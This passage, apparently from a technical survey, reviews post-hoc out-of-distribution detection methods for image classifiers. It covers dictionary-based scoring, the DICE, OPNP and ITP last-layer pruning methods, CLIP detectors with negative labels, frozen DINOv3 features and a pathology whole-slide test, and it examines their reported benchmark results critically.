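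### Building a dictionary from incoming data

Another possible source of information is the stream of inputs that the classifier receives in use. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, collect the most suspicious of these and treat any later input that resembles them as suspicious too:

1. Compare each input with stored ID features and compute a first score, $S_{\text{in}}$, from its similarity to the $k$-th most similar one.
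2. Keep the features of the inputs with the lowest first scores in a dictionary of limited size. When it is full, a more suspicious input replaces the least suspicious one.
3. Measure how similar the input is to the fifth most similar entry in the dictionary, and subtract this similarity from $S_{\text{in}}$.

Suppose inputs A and B both have a first score of 0.6. A has a similarity of 0.9 to its fifth-closest dictionary entry, and B has a similarity of 0.3. Subtracting the similarity from the first score gives final scores of −0.3 for A and 0.3 for B, so the detector treats A as more suspicious.

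The dictionary starts with features of crops from training images that the network isn't confident about. This makes the first scores more stable, although starting with an empty one gave similar results in the long run.

On CIFAR-100, the method raised the far-OOD AUROC of nearest neighbours from 82.4% to 93.6%. On ImageNet-1K, far-OOD AUROC rose from 90.2% to 93.8%, but near-OOD AUROC rose only from 71.1% to 72.7%, still below that of softmax confidence. The dictionary also helped when the OOD data changed over time. When textures, scenes and house numbers arrived one after another in different orders, average AUROC was between 88.9% and 90.7%, compared with 82.4% without the dictionary.

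The main version still needs part of the training set, because it stores features from crops of half the training images. Someone without training data could combine the dictionary with the energy score instead. Yang and colleagues found that this combination raised far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 79.8% to 87.7%, but raised near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K by about one point or less.

The method depends on receiving enough OOD inputs. Its ImageNet dictionary holds 2,048 entries, so if only 100 of the first 10,000 inputs are OOD, a full dictionary will be at least 95% normal images, and the detector becomes more likely to flag similar normal images as OOD. Yang and colleagues observed that detection got worse when the dictionary was so large that normal images accumulated in it. A smaller dictionary reduces the problem, but the right size depends on how common OOD inputs are, which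 is usually unknown. An image's score also depends on which inputs came before it, so the same scan may get a different score a month after a hospital tests the detector.

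## Pruning a finished classifier with training-set statistics

A nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis detector compares every new input with statistics from the training set. Pruning uses the training data only once, before the detector goes into use, to determine which weights of the finished classifier to set to zero. The detector then computes an ordinary energy score with the remaining weights. Chen and colleagues present their pruning method, OPNP (Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning), as a solution to the dilemma they describe, because it needs no retraining and uses every training image.

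### DICE: keeping the largest contributions

Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, had already pruned the last layer of a classifier to improve OOD detection. Each logit is a sum of contributions $W_{ij}\,h_i(x)$, one from each feature $i$, plus a constant. DICE estimates the average contribution of each weight from the mean activation $\bar h_i$ of its feature on the training images:

$$V_{ij} = W_{ij}\,\bar h_i$$

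DICE keeps the weights with the largest $V_{ij}$ and sets the others to zero. In a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, it removes 70% of the last layer's weights, which number about two million. On the older ImageNet tests, this reduced the average FPR95 of the energy score from 58.4% to 34.8%.

DICE ranks weights by their signed average contribution. If three weights have average contributions of 0.5, 0.01 and −0.4, it removes the one at −0.4 first, although the one at 0.01 has less effect on the logit. Ordinary magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero, lowered FPR95 only to 52.8% when it removed the same share of weights. Removing 70% of the weights at random raised it to 76.3%.

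Sun and Li see their results as confirmation that surplus parameters harm OOD detection, but the results at different pruning levels suggest that most of the harm comes from the lowest contributions. On ImageNet, removing the lowest 10% of contributions cut FPR95 to 40.3%, about three-quarters of the full improvement. These are presumably almost all negative contributions, which count as evidence against a class. On CIFAR-10, Sun and Li found an FPR95 of 26.6% without pruning, 21.9% with 10% of the weights removed and 21.8% with 90% removed. The weights removed between the 10% and 90% levels do seem redundant, but removing them made almost no difference to detection.

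Sun and Li argue theoretically that pruning makes logits vary less. If the contributions to a logit are independent, its variance is the sum of their variances, so removing contributions reduces it. With ten contributions of variance 1, the standard deviation is 3.2, and with three it is 1.7. Fewer unknown images then get an unusually high logit by chance. But pruning also reduces the variance for ID images, and it could bring the average logits of ID and OOD images closer together. The theory doesn't rule this out, but it didn't happen when Sun and Li checked on CIFAR-100. The difference between the average largest logits of ID and OOD images was 6.7 without pruning and between 7.3 and 8.0 with 10% to 90% of the weights removed.

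### The OPNP procedure

OPNP ranks weights by how strongly they affect the energy score, and removes both ends of the ranking:

1. For each training image, compute the gradient of the energy score with respect to every weight in the last layer.
2. Average the absolute gradients over all training images. The result, $M_{ij}$, is the sensitivity of the weight from feature $i$ to class $j$.
3. Average $M_{ij}$ over the classes to get the sensitivity $O_i$ of each neuron, meaning the unit that produces feature $i$.
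4. Set the weights with the largest and smallest sensitivities to zero, and do the same to the features of the neurons with the largest and smallest sensitivities.
5. Compute the energy score of each new input with the pruned layer.

The user has to choose the four pruning shares (largest and smallest, for weights and neurons). Chen and colleagues blame overconfidence on redundant parameters, including weights with almost no sensitivity. They also argue that extremely sensitive weights make the network generalise poorly. In both networks they examined, the highest sensitivity was nearly 20 times the average.

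As with ReAct, the original layer can still classify the inputs. For a ResNet-50, the pruned copy of the layer takes about 8 MB, and using it adds one small matrix multiplication per input.

### What the sensitivity measures

The gradient has a simple form. Raising the logit of class $j$ slightly raises the energy score in proportion to the class probability $p_j$, and raising $W_{ij}$ raises that logit in proportion to $h_i$. Therefore

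$$\frac{\partial S_{\text{energy}}}{\partial W_{ij}} = p_j(x)\,h_i(x)$$

In a ResNet, ReLU makes every feature zero or positive, so the absolute value changes nothing. Averaged over $N$ training images, the sensitivity is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_j(x_n)\,h_i(x_n)$$

The class probabilities of each image add up to one, so averaging over the $K$ classes removes them:

$$O_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} M_{ij} = \frac{\bar h_i}{K}$$

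A neuron's sensitivity is therefore its mean training activation divided by the number of classes. Neuron pruning removes the neurons that are most and least active on average, and needs no gradients at all. (If features can be negative, as in many vision transformers, the mean of their absolute values takes the place of $\bar h_i$.)

An accurate classifier gives most training images of class $j$ a probability $p_j$ near 1 and most other images a $p_j$ near 0. If the classes are equally common, the sensitivity $M_{ij}$ of a weight is then roughly the mean of feature $i$ over the images of class $j$, divided by $K$. OPNP therefore gets much the same information from the training set as the Mahalanobis detector gets from its class means. Whatever its size or sign, a weight with low sensitivity connects a class to a feature that images of that class rarely activate.

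### A network with three features and two classes

Suppose the last layer has these weights and no constants:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Feature 3 | 1 | 1 |

The training set has two images. Image A is from class 1 and has the features (4, 0, 1), and image B is from class 2 and has the features (0, 2, 1). Their logits are (5, 3) and (3, 5), so the network gives each image a probability of 0.88 for its own class and 0.12 for the other.

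The sensitivity of the weight from feature 1 to class 1 is $(0.88 \times 4 + 0.12 \times 0)/2 = 1.76$. The others follow in the same way:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Neuron sensitivity | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.76 | 0.24 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Feature 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Feature 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each neuron sensitivity is half the mean activation, as the formula predicts for two classes.

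An unknown image has the features (2, 2, 0), a combination that neither training image has. Its logits are 4 and 5, and its energy score is 5.31, higher than the 5.13 of training images A and B. Removing the two least sensitive weights (feature 2 to class 1 and feature 1 to class 2) changes its logits to 2 and 4 and its energy score to 4.13. The training images now score 5.02, so they correctly rank above the unknown image.

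The result depends on the signs of the removed weights. If those two weights were −1 and −0.5 instead, they would still be the least sensitive, but the unknown image would score 3.05 before pruning and the training images 5.00. Pruning would again give 4.13 and 5.02, cutting the difference from 1.95 to 0.89. OPNP doesn't consider the sign, so only experiments can show whether it helps.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR

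Chen and colleagues tested OPNP on the older ImageNet tests with a ResNet-50. The table shows FPR95.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 55.7% | 59.3% | 64.9% | 53.7% | 58.4% |
| ReAct | 20.4% | 24.2% | 33.9% | 47.3% | 31.4% |
| DICE | 25.6% | 35.2% | 46.5% | 31.7% | 34.8% |
| DICE with ReAct | 18.6% | 25.5% | 36.9% | 28.1% | 27.3% |
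| OPNP, weights only | 23.6% | 30.4% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 34.0% |
| OPNP, neurons only | 18.6% | 26.7% | 32.7% | 38.6% | 29.1% |
| OPNP | 18.9% | 18.5% | 30.1% | 36.2% | 25.9% |
| OPNP with ReAct | 14.7% | 19.7% | 30.2% | 27.8% | 23.1% |

OPNP more than halves the FPR95 of the energy score. Neuron pruning alone provides most of this improvement, and it requires only the mean activation of each feature.

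OPNP leads the strongest baseline, DICE with ReAct, by only 1.3 points, although according to the abstract it "consistently outperforms the existing methods by a large margin". The lead comes entirely from SUN and Places, the two scene collections in which many images are indistinguishable from ID images. On textures, OPNP is eight points worse than this baseline. A fairer comparison adds ReAct to both pruning methods, and OPNP then leads by 4.1 points.

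The comparison also leaves out ASH, although Chen and colleagues discuss it as one of the most closely related methods. ASH-S, published the year before, does better on the same four test sets (22.8%) without using training data for scoring.

Results for a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, were closer together. The average FPR95 was 32.1% for the energy score, 26.3% for ReAct and 26.1% for DICE with ReAct. Pruning only weights gave 24.5%, only neurons 26.2% and both 25.2%, so adding neuron pruning to weight pruning made the detector slightly worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that this network has fewer risky neurons, because it has 768 features instead of 2,048 and no ReLU before the last layer. The choice of settings may also have contributed. The values they searched include zero for both neuron shares, which means pruning only weights. If they searched every combination, the one that did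 best on the validation images was not the best on the test images.

On CIFAR-10, OPNP lowered the energy score's average FPR95 from 9.1% to 6.6%, the same as ReAct. On CIFAR-100, OPNP lowered it from 29.1% to 24.7%, compared with 26.1% for ReAct. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the smaller last layers of these networks.

### How much to prune, and where

Accuracy with the pruned ResNet-50 layer shows how differently the two ends of the ranking behave:

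| Weights removed | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1% |
| Least sensitive 10% | 75.9% |
| Least sensitive 40% | 75.1% |
| Most sensitive 0.1% | 75.1% |
| Most sensitive 1% | 71.6% |
| Most sensitive 5% | 56.4% |

Removing about 2,000 of the most sensitive weights reduced accuracy as much as removing about 820,000 of the least sensitive ones, so the ranking does identify weights that matter for classification. Chen and colleagues also argue that removing the most sensitive weights improves generalisation, but accuracy fell at every pruning level they tested.

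Detection results were good over a fairly wide range of settings, with 10% to 30% of the least sensitive weights and 0.5% to 3% of the most sensitive ones removed. Pruning the most active neurons helped more than pruning the least active ones, which brought only a marginal improvement. This finding fits poorly with the idea that redundant neurons are the main problem.

The choice of weights matters, but pruning weights at random also helps. On SUN, FPR95 was 59.3% without pruning, 49.4% with random weight pruning, 43.4% with magnitude pruning and 30.4% with sensitivity-based pruning. Random pruning therefore achieved about a third of the improvement from sensitivity-based pruning. In the DICE experiments, random pruning made detection worse, but Sun and Li fixed the share of pruned weights at 70%, whereas Chen and colleagues tried several shares for the rival methods and report the best result.

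OPNP works nearly as well with a small part of the training set. With sensitivities estimated from a random 1% of the images, weight pruning had an FPR95 of 32.6% on SUN and 42.3% on Places, compared with 30.4% and 40.8% for the full set. A hospital with a modest collection of ID scans could therefore probably use the method. The other 99% of the images lowered FPR95 by only about two points, so OPNP hardly makes more efficient use of a large training set than the nearest-neighbour detector, which did equally well with a 1% sample.

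Pruning worked best in the last layer. On SUN, the full method had an FPR95 of 18.5% when applied there, 37.1% in the last block of convolutional layers and 55.0% in the first block. Chen and colleagues conclude that overconfidence mainly comes from the last layer. The experiment is better evidence of where pruning helps than of where overconfidence starts, because changing an early layer also disturbs every layer after it.

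Pruning only the last layer leaves the features unchanged, so it can't improve a detector that works on features. Koda, Zolfit and colleagues (2023), in *Pros and Cons of Weight Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, pruned networks for images, text and tables, and found that pruning helped a Mahalanobis detector more than detectors based on logits. They also found that weights useless for classification are often useful for detection, and they advise against judging a weight only by its effect on classification error. OPNP avoids that mistake by measuring the effect on the energy score, but like classification error, the energy score on ID images gives no direct information about what would reveal an unknown image.

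### The OOD samples behind the settings

Chen and colleagues chose OPNP's four pruning shares using 50,000 OOD images from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, and 50,000 ID test images, even though they describe post-hoc detection as an approach that "does not require any OOD samples". The ID images appear to be the same ones used for the main results, since that test set also has 50,000 images. Reusing them probably had little effect, because four settings can't adapt much to 50,000 images. The use of OOD images matters more, because half of the complaint about training-based detectors was that such images are scarce.

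The listed values give 3,528 combinations of the four shares to search. Testing each combination takes little compute if the user stores the features of the validation images, but the user still needs OOD images to test it on.

DICE has one setting, which Sun and Li chose using images of random Gaussian noise, much as for ReAct. Chen and colleagues don't try this for OPNP, but it might work, since they find that detection changes little over a wide range of shares pruned.

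### Why pruning should separate known from unknown images

Chen and colleagues argue that removing the least sensitive weights lowers the logits of OOD images more than those of ID images. They estimate the reduction in the logit of class $j$ as

$$\Delta f_j(x) = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{pruned}} M_{ij}\,|W_{ij}|\,h_i(x)$$

They then assume that the pruned weights, which have low sensitivity on ID images, are on average more sensitive on OOD images:

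$$\sum_{\text{pruned}} M_{ij}^{\text{OOD}} > \sum_{\text{pruned}} M_{ij}^{\text{ID}}$$

They check this inequality on data instead of proving it. The average sensitivity was 0.00024 on OOD images and 0.00018 on ID images. The text describes these as averages over the pruned weights, but the plot's caption refers to the most sensitive 20%, so it is unclear which weights they measured. Some difference would appear even if OOD images had no special property, because weights selected for having the lowest sensitivity on one set of images will tend to have higher sensitivity on a different set.

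The step from the inequality to the logits has a larger gap. Removing a weight lowers the logit by exactly $W_{ij}\,h_i(x)$, so the logit rises if the weight is negative. The argument takes the absolute value, which treats every removal as a reduction. In the experiments, OPNP raised the energy scores of both ID and OOD images, contrary to the argument's prediction, which suggests that many of the removed weights were negative. The scores of OOD images also became less spread out, as in Sun and Li's variance argument, and this may better explain the improvement. Chen and colleagues name the lack of a theoretical guarantee as the main limitation of their work.

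### ITP: a different pruning for every input

DICE and OPNP remove the same weights for every input. A weight that is useful for ID images stays in place even when an unknown image activates its feature far more strongly than any normal image would. Xu and Yang (2025), in *ITP*, therefore prune in two stages. They first compute the mean $\mu_{ij}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{ij}$ of each weight's contribution, using only training images of class $j$. As in DICE, they permanently remove the weights with the lowest mean contributions (30% of them on ImageNet). Then, for each new input, they also remove every weight for which

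$$\frac{W_{ij}\,h_i(x) - \mu_{ij}}{\sigma_{ij}} > \lambda$$

On ImageNet, $\lambda$ is 1.5. If a weight normally contributes 0.4 to its class, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit is 0.7. A contribution of 0.6 stays as it is, and one of 1.5 drops to zero.

The size of the weight cancels out of this test. For a positive weight, the left side is the number of standard deviations between the feature and its mean for class $j$. ITP therefore checks each feature against its normal range for each class, while ReAct uses one upper limit for all features and classes.

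The two stages work better together than separately. On the older ImageNet tests, average FPR95 was 58.4% without pruning, 34.0% with only the permanent stage, 51.4% with only the per-input stage and 22.5% with both. Adding ReAct lowered the average to 20.4%. ITP did much better than OPNP on textures (17.1% against 36.2%) but worse on SUN (25.8% against 18.5%). Compared with ASH-S, ITP had almost the same FPR95 and a slightly lower AUROC (94.6% against 95.1%).

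ITP improves detection with the energy score and the largest logit far more than with softmax confidence, whose FPR95 fell only from 67.0% to 62.4%. Pruning therefore seems to work mainly by changing the overall level of the logits, which does not affect softmax confidence.

Xu and Yang chose both settings using Gaussian noise, so ITP needs no OOD images. It also needs few ID images: two per class reduced FPR95 by 29 points, and 30 per class gave nearly the same result as the whole training set. However, a poor choice of $\lambda$ can make detection worse than it is without pruning. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and only 10% of the weights permanently removed, FPR95 was 73.2%.

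Preparing ITP for ImageNet took about 14 minutes with all training images and 26 seconds with 30 per class. Xu and Yang measured 8.8 hours for OPNP, because it computed gradients for one image at a time. The formula for $M_{ij}$ gives the same sensitivities from a forward pass, as the class probabilities multiplied by the activations. A program can do this for a whole batch at once, so OPNP should take about as long as ITP.

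Xu and Yang (2026), in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, later argued that classifiers rely on too few dominant weights, which an unknown image can activate by accident. This moved further away from the idea that surplus weights are the problem. Their method limits each weight's contribution during training so that each decision depends on more weights, which makes the detector training-based again. It raised near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 87.6% to 91.6% but left it at 82.5% on ImageNet-200.

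### Tests by other researchers

Xu and Yang reran OPNP on the CIFAR datasets with a DenseNet, the type of network Sun and Li had used. They had an interest in the outcome, since they were proposing a competing method, but the comparison between OPNP and DICE doesn't involve that method. The table shows average FPR95 over six test sets.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 26.6% | 68.5% |
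| DICE | 20.8% | 49.7% |
| OPNP | 22.1% | 51.8% |
| ITP | 16.7% | 35.0% |
| DICE with ReAct | 16.5% | 49.6% |
| OPNP with ReAct | 18.5% | 43.0% |

OPNP clearly improved on the energy score here too, but it was slightly worse than DICE in both tests. It beat DICE only on CIFAR-100 with ReAct added. Xu and Yang copied Chen and colleagues' published figures for ImageNet, so their ImageNet results are not an independent check of the main result.

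OpenOOD v1.5 includes DICE but not OPNP. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. The ITP figures come from Xu and Yang, who used the same benchmark, and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy score | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| DICE | 73.1% | 91.0% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ITP | 77.4% | 94.2% |
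| ITP with ReAct | 77.6% | 94.8% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% |

DICE did less than two points better than the energy score on far-OOD images and almost three points worse on near-OOD images, where it fell below plain softmax confidence. Using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured a near-OOD AUROC of 78.3% for DICE and 88.0% for softmax confidence. ITP avoids this drop on ImageNet but still scores lower than ASH.

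A near-OOD image may differ from a known class mainly in details that lower that class's score, and DICE removes many of the negative weights through which they do so. This would explain DICE's poor near-OOD results, although nobody has tested the explanation directly. OPNP may have the same weakness, since it also seems to remove many negative weights. Chen and colleagues report no results on the near-OOD sets of OpenOOD v1.5, so anyone who expects unknown inputs that resemble the known classes should test OPNP on them before choosing it over softmax confidence.

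## Detectors built on large pretrained models

Most of the detectors described so far start from a classifier trained on a known set of labelled images. Many classifiers are now built on a large model that its developers pretrained on a vast general collection of images or text. Most users couldn't repeat that pretraining, so they can't apply a method such as LogitNorm, which changes how the whole network learns. They often can't inspect the pretraining data either, because developers don't always disclose it. They do have a task of their own, with a list of classes and perhaps some examples.

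### What counts as in-distribution

Lu and colleagues point out that, for a pretrained model, "in-distribution" refers to the user's task, not the pretraining data. If the task is to tell cats from dogs, a fox is OOD even if the pretraining data included foxes. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) introduces the term PT-OOD for OOD inputs that overlap with the pretraining data.

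The standard tests contain many such inputs. For example, the near-OOD set SSB-hard consists of classes from ImageNet-21K. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ImageNet classifiers, five of which had learned ImageNet-21K's labels before their final training on the 1,000 known classes.

Seeing an unknown class during pretraining probably helps if the model has learned to separate it from the known classes. Lu and colleagues cite evidence that detectors do much worse on PT-OOD inputs when a linear boundary separates the classes poorly in feature space. Good results on familiar objects may therefore not carry over to something absent from the pretraining data, such as a newly described disease.

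### Outliers in words

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Its developers trained them together on captioned images so that an image's vector $h$ points in a similar direction to the vector of a fitting text. To classify an image, the user puts each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the class whose phrase vector has the highest cosine similarity with $h$. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no images of the known classes, which are defined only by the list of names.

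The simplest detector for CLIP, maximum concept matching (MCM), applies the softmax to the similarities and uses the largest result. It has the same weakness as softmax confidence, because it measures only how far the best name leads the others. Suppose a photograph of a house has a similarity of 0.17 to "dog" and 0.12 to "cat", and the detector divides these by 0.01 before the softmax. "Dog" then gets 99.3%, although 0.17 is a poor match. (Matching pairs in CLIP typically reach about 0.3.)

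Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, solve this by adding the names of other things. Their method, NegLabel, works as follows:

1. Take tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a lexical database of English.
2. Compare each word with all the known class names, and record its similarity to a name near the top of the ranking. With 1,000 classes, this is roughly the 50th most similar name.
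3. Keep the 10,000 words for which this similarity is lowest.
4. Score each image by the share of its total similarity that belongs to the known names.

If $t_1, \dots, t_K$ are the text vectors of the known names and $\tilde t_1, \dots, \tilde t_M$ those of the added words, the score is

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h,\,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h,\,t_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\cos(h,\,\tilde t_j)/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.01$$

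If the only added word is "house", with a similarity of 0.30, the photograph's score falls to about 0.0002%. The full method also splits the words into 100 groups and averages the groups' scores, so an accidental match with one word hardly changes the result. This lowered FPR95 from 28.2% to 25.4%.

Jiang and colleagues use a counting argument to explain why many words help. If each added word has a 1% chance of matching a known image and a 2% chance of matching an unknown one, 100 words produce on average 1 and 2 matches, a difference that random variation can easily hide. With 10,000 words, the averages are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of only 10 and 14. The argument assumes that the words are independent and equally informative, which becomes less true as the list grows. FPR95 was 36.1% with 1,000 words, 25.4% with 10,000 and 31.7% with 50,000.

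Averaged over the older ImageNet tests, NegLabel had an FPR95 of 25.4% and an AUROC of 94.2%. MCM had an FPR95 of 43.9%, and NPOS, which needs labelled training images, had 37.9%. NegLabel's FPR95 ranged from 1.9% on iNaturalist to 43.6% on textures. It adds about a millisecond per image, and choosing the words takes a few minutes.

#### When the unknown class has a similar name

NegLabel keeps words that are unlike the known class names, so it tends to discard the ones that would help detect near-OOD images. For example, it may discard "fox" because it is close to "dog". A photograph of a fox with a similarity of 0.25 to "dog" and at most 0.15 to any remaining word can then score above 99.9%. Adding "fox", with a similarity of 0.30 to the photograph, would lower the score to 0.7%.

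Rozumnyi and colleagues measured this effect on 655 images from ImageNet's validation set. Each carries the label of a known class but shows something else, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) labelled as an electric ray. Two annotators checked each image independently, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. The images are unusually hard because people accepted them as members of a known class when ImageNet's creators collected them. The table gives the average FPR95 across eight image–text models, along with the values for the version of CLIP that Jiang and colleagues used and for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind.

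| Added words | Average of eight models | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 77.8% | 87.0% | 71.8% |
| 5,000 WordNet words, chosen as in NegLabel | 74.6% | 80.2% | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 similar classes, written by a language model | 58.6% | 73.4% | 51.3% |
| The correct names of the unknown objects | 13.8% | 33.6% | 6.0% |

The third row uses 20 close relatives of every known class, generated by a GPT model. These words helped far more than WordNet's, and combining the two lists did not improve results further on average. GPT-5.4 also described the images for the annotators, which may slightly favour words from a related model. The last row uses the correct names, which nobody can supply in practice, but it shows that the newer models' features already contain most of the information needed to detect these images. Outlier words therefore behave much like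 outlier images, and those that resemble the future unknown inputs help most.

*COOkeD* (2025) also reports a wide gap between near-OOD and far-OOD results for CLIP-based detectors. Adding a classifier trained on the ID images narrowed this gap. When the known classes were textures, no existing detector in its comparison exceeded 70% AUROC on near-OOD images. On datasets difficult for zero-shot CLIP, NegLabel often did worse than MCM. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) likewise concludes that rankings of zero-shot detectors do not transfer, so a published ranking is a weak basis for choosing a detector.

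### Frozen features from a self-supervised encoder

Someone who has ID images can use them with an encoder such as DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions. *DINOv3* (2025) describes its successor. The user keeps the encoder's weights fixed, runs the training images through it once and stores their feature vectors. The user can then train a linear classifier on the vectors and compute a score from its logits, or measure distances with a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour detector. Both methods count as training-free because the only training involved is ordinary classifier training for the linear layer.

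In an early study on ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP, a fully supervised network and a linear classifier on DINOv2, all of the same size. They used only two detectors, softmax confidence and the largest logit, because most others didn't work with zero-shot CLIP. DINOv2 beat the supervised network in every OOD test and in classification accuracy. CLIP was clearly better than the supervised network on far-OOD images, but its near-OOD results were mixed.

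*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) shows that the size of the encoder matters a great deal. Its Mahalanobis detector uses a single mean and covariance fitted to all the training features, so it needs no class labels. The table shows the detector's AUROC on near-OOD images.

| Frozen encoder | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 against NINCO |
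|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 86.4% | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| DINOv3, base | 92.3% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| DINOv3, large | 97.0% | 86.5% | 90.8% |

On the two ImageNet-200 tests, the large encoder averaged 88.7%. The best near-OOD result for ImageNet-200 in the main comparison by Zhang and colleagues was 84.8%, from Outlier Exposure with a ResNet-18. But the two smaller encoders did worse than plain softmax confidence on an ordinary ResNet-18, which scored 83.3%, so frozen features are not always better than those of a small network trained for the task.

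Barkley and colleagues also tested a more complex detector, which trains a small diffusion model on the stored features. On ImageNet-200, it did 9.3 points worse than the Mahalanobis detector with the small encoder. With the large encoder, whose features were better, the gap was only 0.5 points, so the choice between these two detectors hardly mattered.

Classification accuracy is a poor guide for choosing an encoder for OOD detection. According to *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025), models that were over ten points more accurate than others often detected OOD images no better. The relative Mahalanobis score usually outperformed the plain one, and it helped most for pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet.

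The 655 mislabelled images remain difficult for these detectors too. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 post-hoc detectors on each of their eight classifiers and reported the best result for each classifier. A linear classifier on the largest DINOv3 encoder had an FPR95 of 64.4%, compared with 80.2% for a ResNet-50. EVA-02, a fine-tuned network with about a twentieth as many parameters as that encoder, had an FPR95 of 65.0%. The 0.6-point difference between EVA-02 and the DINOv3 classifier is well within sampling error for 655 images. EVA-02's FPR95 on NINCO was 16.9%, so good results on an established near-OOD set don't guarantee good results on harder images.

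SigLIP 2 with the language model's list of similar classes had a lower FPR95 (51.3%) than any of these classifiers, although it used no ImageNet training images. For such images, listing similar classes seems to help more than the training-data prior does.

### Light training with a few labelled images

Training only a small number of new parameters is a middle course between using a pretrained model as it is and fine-tuning all of it. Prompt learning replaces the fixed words around a class name, such as "a photo of a", with trained vectors. An adapter is a small trainable module added to the frozen model. Both methods need a few labelled images per class and no auxiliary outliers. With 16 images per class, for example, a 1,000-class task would need 16,000 images, slightly more than 1% of the ImageNet training set.

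LoCoOp, a prompt-learning method, uses parts of the ID images in place of outliers. It picks out patches that don't show the labelled object, such as the grass behind a dog, and trains the prompts to make the model's class predictions for those patches uncertain. Outlier Exposure does much the same with whole outlier images. NegPrompt learns additional negative prompts to mark the boundaries of the known classes.

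Lu and colleagues list results for these methods with CLIP on the older ImageNet tests. The average FPR95 was 38.9% for CoOp, which learns prompts only for classification, 28.7% for LoCoOp and 23.0% for NegPrompt. (Their table gives CoOp's average as 51.7%, which doesn't match its four separate results.) All three beat MCM, but only NegPrompt beat NegLabel, which uses no images. CSP, another zero-shot method with a different list of added words, reached 17.5%. A few labelled images therefore help, but a better list of words may help more and doesn't require them.

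Light training may also be safer than full fine-tuning, which can make a model lose information about things outside the task. Lu and colleagues cite two studies of image–text models in which training a small number of parameters led to better OOD detection than conventional fine-tuning.

### A test on pathology slides

In medicine, a pretrained model can reduce the need for scarce data. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, tested this on more than 14,700 scanned tissue slides from five sources. In the main experiments, the known classes were the two most common types of lung cancer. Their detector, ZIO, uses TITAN, an image–text model for pathology, and needs only the class names and one slide per class:

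1. Compute the text vector of each class by averaging over several synonyms and phrases.
2. Compute the image vector of one example slide of each class.
3. Average the two vectors to get a prototype for the class.
4. Score a new slide by its cosine similarity to the closest prototype.

ZIO was compared with 40 other detectors. These results are for pancreatic cancer, a near-OOD case because its tissue closely resembles that of one of the known lung cancers.

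| Detector | Data from the task | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class names only | none | 91.0% | 46.4% |
| Example slides only | one slide per class | 94.0% | 26.2% |
| ZIO | one slide per class | 96.6% | 18.9% |
| Softmax confidence | 1,293 labelled slides | 80.9% | 79.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 1,293 labelled slides | 80.9% | 80.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 1,293 labelled slides | 91.1% | 51.1% |
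| Outlier Exposure | the same, plus 516 kidney-cancer slides | 83.6% | 80.2% |

ZIO's AUROC ranged from 95.1% to 98.8% across eight near-OOD test sets, but the comparison probably understates how well the other detectors could do. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on the slide vectors, treating each list of 768 numbers as an image one pixel high. A ResNet detects patterns among neighbouring pixels, but neighbouring numbers in such a vector have no special relationship. Class names alone did about as well as the Mahalanobis detector, which suggests that the ResNet lost useful information. Applying the distance detectors directly to the slide vectors would be a fairer test.

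Rare lung cancers, which are among the unknown cases a lung-cancer classifier is most likely to receive, were harder to detect than non-cancerous lung conditions. ZIO's AUROC was 87.0% for slides of rare cancers and above 97% for slides of non-cancerous conditions. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC for rare cancers was 79.7%.

Results also depend on which slide the user picks. Kahya and colleagues repeated each test with 30 random choices. For one set of breast-cancer slides, FPR95 averaged 27.0% with a standard deviation of 14.8 points. In a test with brain tumours, using ten slides per class reduced the standard deviation of AUROC from 1.6 points to 0.3.

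Class names can also leave out important visual information, such as how a slide was stained. In one experiment, the known slides had an unusual stain and the unknown ones were brain tumours with the ordinary stain. Using the text vectors alone gave an AUROC of 14.7%, which means that unknown slides usually scored as more familiar than known ones. Adding one example slide per class raised the AUROC to 99.6%.

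### Detecting foreign text with a language model

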